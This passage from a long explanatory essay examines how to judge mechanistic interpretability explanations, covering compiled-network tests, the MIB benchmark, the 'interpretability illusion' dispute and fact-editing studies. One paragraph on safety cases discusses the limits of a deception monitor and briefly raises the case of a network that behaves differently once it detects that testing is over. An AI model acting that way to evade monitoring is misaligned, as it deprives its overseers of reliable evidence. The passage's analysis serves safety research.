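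These networks are also so small that researchers can find their accuracy without a proof. In larger ones, Gross and colleagues expect the worst-case errors of successive components to compound until the guarantee is useless, even if the actual errors are small. Researchers also write the proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. So researchers can't yet use this method to decide between explanations of a language model.

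### Testing methods on known mechanisms

Researchers can also test a method on a system whose mechanism they already know, and trust it more elsewhere if it gets the right answer. Jonas and Kording ran such a test on a microprocessor. Besides removing transistors, they looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, and found some with strong "tuning" of the kind neuroscientists look for in cells. But they could tell from the chip's design that these transistors had only a very indirect connection with brightness.

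Researchers can build a transformer whose mechanism they already know. In 2021 Gail Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose basic steps are ones a transformer can perform. David Lindner and colleagues' Tracr (2023) compiles RASP programs into a transformer's weights. Researchers can then apply an interpretability method to the compiled network and compare the resulting explanation with the program.

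One objection is that whoever plants a mechanism has already described it in the investigator's terms. A compiled network keeps each program variable in its own directions, so a method that looks for directions will probably do well. If training produces a different kind of organization, we can infer little about trained networks from that success. Sutter and colleagues' experiment with known algorithms has the same weakness, because they trained the networks to keep each variable in fixed units.

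These tests are still useful despite the objection, because if a method cannot find a mechanism planted in convenient terms, we have little reason to trust it on harder cases. Researchers can also test methods on a system designed for another purpose. Engineers describe a microprocessor in terms of logic gates and registers, not tuned cells, and the neuroscientists' methods did badly on it. This suggests that shared terms matter, though one chip is not much evidence.

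The group networks avoid part of the problem because nobody planted their mechanism, and mathematics provides an independent way to check proposed algorithms. Investigators still influenced what they found. Both earlier teams described the networks in existing mathematical terms. But Wu and colleagues had to coin a term, "ρ-set", for the sets of points in their account, so the investigators' original vocabulary did not determine the outcome.

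*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a standard benchmark with four tasks and five language models. One competition is for finding circuits, and the other is for locating a variable, such as the position of a name. Most of these models learned their mechanisms in ordinary training, so the benchmark cannot check every result against a known answer. Instead, it scores circuits by their faithfulness at a range of sizes, and variables by whether interventions on them change the output as expected.

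The best circuit methods either estimated each component's importance or learned which components to keep. Distributed alignment search was best at locating variables, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single units. The objection about shared terms applies here too, because distributed alignment search trains on the variable the investigator named, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without being given a variable. The result counts against using these features to locate a chosen variable, but not necessarily against using them to discover one that nobody has named.

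In a later competition on the same benchmark, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. They also located variables much better by using non-linear methods. Given Sutter and colleagues' results with non-linear maps, the improvement in locating variables is hard to interpret without scores on untrained networks.

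### When are two interpretations the same?

Two teams may also disagree only in wording. To tell whether they do, we need to know when two interpretations count as the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

By this criterion, the matrix and coset accounts seem to differ, although all of Wu and colleagues' networks had both properties. Suppose a unit in a triangle network receives the trace of the matrix for *x*. This number depends on a single representation, but it is not constant on cosets. For example, leaving every object in place has trace 2, while swapping the objects at corners 2 and 3 has trace 0, even though both keep the first object in place. If we could build a working network from such units, it would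 fit the matrix account but not the coset account.

Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation. To compare networks A and B, they make variants of each by changing components that do not contribute to the behaviour. They measure how close two variants are by how well a linear map can turn one's activations into the other's. If A and B share an interpretation, a variant of A should be closer to a variant of B about as often as it is to another variant of A. Their score, congruity, is then near 1. It is 0 if each network's variants are always closer to one another than to the other network's variants.

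They first tested the score on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six programs for this in RASP, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how similar two algorithms were.

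They then measured congruity on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier studies had concluded that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit, while Pythia networks of different sizes share another. The scores were mostly consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia networks were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 networks, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. If the result holds up, researchers could study a small network and apply the explanation to a larger one that would take too many resources to examine directly.

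The test on Pythia and GPT-2 is less independent than the one on compiled programs. Sun and Toneva made the variants by changing components outside the circuits that the earlier studies had found, and they took the expected answer from the same studies. If those circuits are wrong, some of the variants may not share the original network's interpretation.

Investigators using the criterion must also choose which alignment maps to allow, and whether a network implements an interpretation depends on that choice. Sun and Toneva point out that if all maps are allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies, and very different networks count as implementing the same interpretation. Congruity compares two networks but doesn't describe what either one does. We could infer from a high score between two group networks that one explanation should cover both, but not whether that explanation should involve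 matrices, cosets or heights.

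## Is it enough that an explanation predicts and controls the network?

On the *pragmatic* view, an explanation is good if it helps us predict what a network will do and change it in the way we intend. Two explanations that do this equally well are equally good, even if they name different parts, so having several is not a defect. Someone who only wants to predict or change a group network's behavior may not care whether it uses matrices, cosets or heights, and on this view they aren't missing anything.

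This view has the advantage that we can measure success. *Evaluating Explanations* also counts it as a merit if an explanation is useful in a later task, such as making a network forget something. But it treats usefulness as one merit among several, while a strict pragmatist would require only usefulness.

However, an explanation can let us control a network without letting us predict what it does when we leave it alone. For control, we only have to know what the network does after we interfere, and our interference may work through a mechanism that the network never uses by itself.

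### A pathway that is normally idle

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network small enough to work out by hand. Its input is a number *x*, its three hidden units have the activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

0 × *h*<sub>1</sub> + 2 × *h*<sub>2</sub> + 1 × *h*<sub>3</sub> = *x*.

The network copies its input to its output through *h*<sub>3</sub>. The first unit also holds *x*, but it is *disconnected*, because changing it would not change the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but is zero for every input.

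Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which lies halfway between *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>. The activations in the two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along *v* is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the difference in *h*<sub>1</sub> between the runs to change *h*<sub>2</sub>, which affects the output. Nothing connects these two units in an ordinary run, but *v* seems to carry the input because patching along it gives the same output as patching *h*<sub>3</sub>.

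Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that carries the order of the names in sentences about Mary and John. They searched first in an MLP between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it, and then in the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer adds to. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name was ahead on average, and a negative reduction means that the lead grew.

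| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the disconnected part is whatever doesn't affect where the three name movers attend. Removing it made little difference to the patch's effect there, but removing the disconnected part in the MLP eliminated most of the effect. The MLP has 3,072 units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They call the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion" because the patch creates a signal that an investigator would think was already there.

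### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject this label. Their team includes the developers of distributed alignment search and is not the one that studied the group networks. They repeated the experiment and got similar results, so the two sides disagree mainly about what the results mean.

They object, among other things, to measuring the correct name's lead. Patching the MLP direction changed the network's answer in only about 4% of tests, compared with 70% for the residual stream, and they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that a reduced lead may mean little. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, its lead is halved but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already explained that they measured the lead because several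 components often share one signal, so three components with this effect would together change the answer. The effect is also much larger than in the example, since reducing an average lead of 3.5 by 46.7% lowers the odds on "Mary" from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

Another objection is that the test for an illusion would reject good explanations. In the small network, the direction of *h*<sub>3</sub> is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu, Geiger and colleagues patched only the second part, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to classify *h*<sub>3</sub> as an illusion, even though that unit obviously carries the signal.

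This result depends on the length of the direction vector, which should be 1 but is about 0.45 for (0, 0.4, 0.2). Rescaling it to length 1 makes the output exactly 5, although Wu, Geiger and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make *h*<sub>3</sub> look even worse. The test still cannot identify the right direction in this network, because *v* also gives 5 with rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6 and looks better than *h*<sub>3</sub>. This problem may be peculiar to networks with a single output.

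They also argue, more generally, that inputs cause activations to vary in many directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful representation will usually have a disconnected part. They are right about this, but *v* is still suspect because its effect depends on a value the network never reaches by itself. The patch along *v* set *h*<sub>2</sub> to 2, although *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0 for every input. Patching *h*<sub>3</sub> alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, but that combination is unusual only because of *h*<sub>1</sub>, which has no effect.

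Both sides accept that the choice of axes matters. Makelov and colleagues show that we can rotate the hidden layer of the small network so that *v* takes the role of *h*<sub>3</sub>. But they argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 small would have to mix the activations of an MLP with those of the residual stream, and that researchers have found different components doing different kinds of work. They also argue that every MLP between two components that communicate probably contains a direction like the one they found, and that it would be surprising if all of these MLPs took part. Their verdict therefore relies on how the network's designers divided it into parts, and they admit that they have no definition of the true explanation.

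The two teams want explanations for different purposes. Wu, Geiger and colleagues judge an algorithm by how well it lets us control the network. If every interchange intervention has the predicted result, they call the algorithm faithful "under the set of interventions we perform". Makelov and colleagues want to know which parts carry the information when nobody intervenes. Patching the MLP direction can shift the network towards the other name even if the network makes no use of this direction. That shift is enough for an engineer who wants to steer the network, but a researcher who reports that GPT-2 small keeps the order of the names in this MLP is right only if the network uses the direction.

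### Locating a fact and changing it

Researchers who edit facts in language models face the same problem. They often locate a fact by *causal tracing*. For example, a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations one place at a time. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that place carries information about the fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues used such results in 2022 to decide which layers to edit. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP so that the network gives a different answer, such as a false location.

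Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completes correctly. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

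These last figures are less striking than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the layer was a weaker predictor of an edit's success, yet tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when they designed the edit to resemble tracing, including its use of noise.

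Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact is during a run, while editing shows where a change can override it. Makelov and colleagues suggest how an edit could succeed in a place that doesn't store the fact. They showed that a ROME edit is often nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in an MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working. A successful edit may therefore use a dormant pathway. That is fine for someone who only wants a different answer, but the edit's success isn't evidence that the MLP stored the old one.

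*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) suggests that successfully controlling a network by editing chosen components doesn't show that those components are special. Wang and Veitch started from a method that makes a network answer more truthfully by adding a fixed direction to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method chooses the heads whose activations best allow a probe to tell true answers from false ones. These 16 did much better than random sets of 16. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the chosen heads and many of the random sets did about as well as the same training applied without restriction. They also tried 24 single heads, and 5 worked just as well on their own, though none of the 5 had a high probe accuracy.

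If such a powerful search adds something new to the network, random heads are bound to work. That would support Wang and Veitch's conclusion, since the same search could also have added something new when applied to the chosen heads. The chosen heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some connection with truthfulness that did not show up in the written answers.

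Later findings are more mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers where tracing located facts were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98, but in Dream the correlation was 0.33. Other ways of locating the facts agreed with tracing in both models, so the use of tracing doesn't explain the mismatch in Dream. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it is a correlation across layers, and their main finding was that tracing fails to predict which individual facts can be changed by editing a given layer.

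*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating particular attention heads removes particular capabilities. This too is compatible with Wang and Veitch's result, because ablation tests only whether the trained network depends on those heads, not whether training could have given their role to others.

### What the laboratories want

Some laboratories have moved towards the pragmatic view. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who had also worked on the paper about illusions, and colleagues on the same team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wrote that they had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer networks.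 They now start from a problem that matters for safety, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks with a clear result.

Others still hope for a full explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that he wanted interpretability to work like an MRI scan for AI, and thought this might be possible in five to ten years. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of fully understanding networks, citing progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Some of that progress came from training transformers with mostly zero weights. These networks have much smaller circuits, but training them this way is the redesign that Kästner and Crook recommend, and it doesn't show whether ordinary networks have equally simple circuits.

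AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability is based on a mistake. The weights of an advanced network take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can grasp is perhaps a paragraph long. If such a short explanation were adequate, the article argues, we could probably have built a much simpler network. A short explanation also has to omit unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. The article recommends *representation engineering*, which identifies patterns of activity across many units and strengthens or weakens them. The article's author has used this method to make networks more honest.

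The argument about length is convincing against a short explanation of everything a network does. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, because we can infer little about how complicated that behaviour is from the number of weights in the whole network. The argument about unusual cases is better, but it applies equally to the alternative. A direction for honesty is an even shorter summary of a network than a circuit is, and we only know that it works in the cases where someone has tried it.

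### Inputs that nobody has tested

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has to cover inputs nobody has tried, which is the main difficulty for the pragmatic view.

Suppose a monitor that checks a network for deception makes no mistakes in 10,000 test cases. If the monitor's true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.03%. We can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is no higher than 0.03%, but at that rate the monitor could still make 30,000 errors in 100 million requests. This limit also assumes that the requests resemble the test cases. It doesn't apply to requests that an attacker has designed, or to situations in which the network behaves differently because it detects that the test is over.

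The small network with three hidden units shows that an explanation can predict and control a network and still be misleading. An investigator who thinks that *v* carries the input can predict the output perfectly, because (*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 is always *x*/√2, and can set the output by patching along *v*. But suppose the developers train the network further with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training maintains only the weights that the output depends on, so the weight that copies *x* into *h*<sub>1</sub> shrinks towards zero and the hidden activations become (0, 0, *x*). The output stays the same for every input, but the investigator's monitor now always reads zero and patching along *v* does nothing, whereas monitoring and patching *h*<sub>3</sub> would still work.

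A pragmatist can reply that the first explanation was less useful than it seemed, since it stopped working after an update. This is true, but we learned it only afterwards. Before the update, the two explanations predicted and controlled the network equally well, and we preferred *h*<sub>3</sub> because the network used it. If pragmatists count success in future cases as part of usefulness, they need advance evidence about those cases, and which pathway the network uses is among the best evidence available.

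Knowing the pathway doesn't guarantee correct predictions either, because GPT-2 small might use other heads for kinds of sentence that Wang and colleagues did not test. A mechanistic explanation supports a claim about untested inputs only if we also have reason to think the same mechanism handles them. For tiny networks, a proof can provide that reason, but for a language model we have to judge which inputs are alike.

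### Showing the investigator's choices

Researchers could make an explanation easier to assess by stating the choices behind it. We can see what several proposals would require by applying them to the claim that a direction in GPT-2 small's MLP carries the order of the names.

Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for such directions in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass them, and checking more than the final output. Anyone claiming that the network keeps the order of the names in this direction would have to report that the effect falls from 46.7% to 13.5% without the disconnected part, and that patching the whole MLP has the opposite effect. Wang and Veitch's results suggest also searching equally hard for directions in other places. If many of those work just as well, a researcher can claim that the original direction influences the answer, but not that the network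 keeps the order there.

*Evaluating Explanations* proposes a longer list of *explanatory virtues* as signs that an explanation is true. They include accuracy on the data used to build the explanation, success on new data, simplicity, and unification, which is the ability to account for several findings together. Another is being *hard to vary*, which means that no small change would raise the explanation's score. The score is the logarithm of the probability the explanation gives to the data, minus the explanation's complexity. Suppose an explanation takes 50 bits to state and the logarithm (to base 2) is −20, for a score of −70. Adding an exception takes another 10 bits and raises the logarithm to −14. That lowers the score to −74, so the exception isn't worth adding.

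Such a rule could replace arbitrary decisions like Wang and colleagues' 2% cut-off for backup heads, because each extra head would have to improve the predictions enough to justify including it. Whoever made the claim about the MLP would have to report results on new sentences and whether the direction also explains other findings. Under the framework, circuits score poorly on unification because researchers usually study one task at a time and give no credit for parts that several tasks share. Sparse autoencoders may be too easy to vary by the framework's standards, since some of their features have little effect on the network's output. But the framework doesn't settle how to measure simplicity, and investigators who use different measures may rank the same explanations differently.

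Hu and colleagues start from the principle that every inference about a mechanism depends on the method of measurement. They cite evidence that patching results vary with how researchers corrupt the input and how they measure success. Under this principle, the claim about the MLP couldn't rest on the 46.7% figure alone. The same patch changed only 4.2% of the answers, and a reader needs both figures to judge how much the patch achieved.

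Hu and colleagues also distinguish between showing that a part matters and showing what it does. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbed other circuits, so its effect did not reveal the region's own function. An author who applies this distinction would say what operation the MLP direction performs, and predict which later activations a patch should change and which it should not. Under Mahale's test for regulatory filings, the author would also report the share of defensible settings that lead to the same claim.

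These requirements would expose many of the investigator's choices, but only those that somebody thinks to report or vary. In the small network, patching the connected part of *h*<sub>3</sub> gives 1.8 or 5 depending on whether the direction is rescaled to length 1, a choice that Wu, Geiger and colleagues mention only in a footnote.
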